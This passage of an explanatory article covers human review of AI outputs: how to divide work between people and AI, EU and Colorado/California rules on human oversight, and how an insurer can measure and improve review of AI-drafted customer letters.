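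Dividing the work may be better than having the person and the AI decide the same thing. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the earlier analysis contained just three experiments with a division fixed in advance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends settling a few matters beforehand, including who is more competent at each task, who has information the other lacks, and when to collect both judgements before either party sees the other's. At the insurer, software could compare the deductibles while the reviewer decides whether the letter answers the customer's question.

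### What the law asks for

The law may require human review whatever the audit finds. In the European Union, *Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

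An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 covers what people are able to do, but a reviewer with every tool she needs can still approve drafts unread. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Awareness of the bias is a particularly weak target, since warnings seem to do little for reviewers' performance. A catch rate on planted defects would be better evidence, although the article doesn't require one.

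The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. Separate verification is important because primed checks achieved so little on children's wards.

Colorado's rules cover the reviewer's actions in more detail. The state's Attorney General adopted them on November 19, 2026 for software that influences important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. If software scores, ranks or recommends a candidate and the employer looks at the output before or while deciding, the state presumes that the software materially influenced the decision.

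The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the person who decided also analysed substantial other information, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but records of the interviews and the work-sample review can probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it this way.

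The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. If the law applies, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation within 30 days and can request a human review where one is commercially reasonable. The employer must complete the review within 45 days without help from AI. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required the explanation to describe the role of any human reviewer. According to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), the statute requires the reviewer to be trained, have the power to change the decision, and consider the relevant evidence rather than simply default to the software's output.

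Many drafting tools will fall outside the law. The statute, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, exempts tools used solely to draft, summarise or organise information "for human review of administrative processing". That may cover software that words a routine letter, but probably not software that recommends refusing someone insurance.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, however, the adopted rules were not yet final, and a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

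California's rules start on the same day but treat human review differently. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when software substantially replaces human decisions. A company avoids them if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, by contrast, a tool can come under the law merely because a person looks at its score.

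All of these tests are about how people review, and a reviewer can pass them while making the decisions worse. Colorado's list of evidence includes decisions that went against the software's output. Such decisions are a reasonable sign of independence, but counting them is a kind of edit rate and has the same flaw. A recruiter who overrules good recommendations to build a record would look independent but hire worse candidates. Employers still need to measure the review's errors to know whether it is any good.

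### After a poor result

An insurer whose review performs badly can often repair it. If the reviewer misses wrong deductibles, the insurer should put the policy summary on her screen. If she spoils too many sound letters, she could mark doubtful passages and leave them unchanged until a colleague confirms the correction. Halving the share of sound letters she spoils, from 1% to 0.5%, would lower the turning point from 1.6% to 0.8%.

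Narrowing the review can improve the result as well as save time. In the earlier example, an automated checker flagged 150 letters with 21 defects and left 850 letters with nine. The flagged letters are far above the turning point and the others are below it. With a 60% catch rate and 1% of sound letters spoiled, the options look like this:

| | Defects in flagged letters | Defects in other letters | Total |
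|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Review everything | about 10 | about 12 | about 22 |
| Review only flagged letters | about 10 | 9 | about 19 |

The insurer sends out fewer defects, with 15% of the reading, by reviewing only the flagged letters. It should still audit a sample of the unflagged letters, but the auditor should report problems instead of rewriting sentences.

Replacing the reviewer with an automated checker makes sense if the checker catches more of the same planted defects than she does, as one did with dangerous commands in the Claude Code trial, and doesn't stop too many good letters. The insurer should also look at which defects only the reviewer caught. If there are several, and they all involve something the checker can't access, she may be worth keeping for that kind of letter.

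The last option is to keep the review even though it doesn't improve the letters, because somebody should be accountable for them. Fuqua (2026) argues in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* that this can be legitimate, particularly in regulated work, as long as the organisation is honest about the trade-off. The insurer should then tell customers how to reach the reviewer and find another way to catch the wrong deductible.
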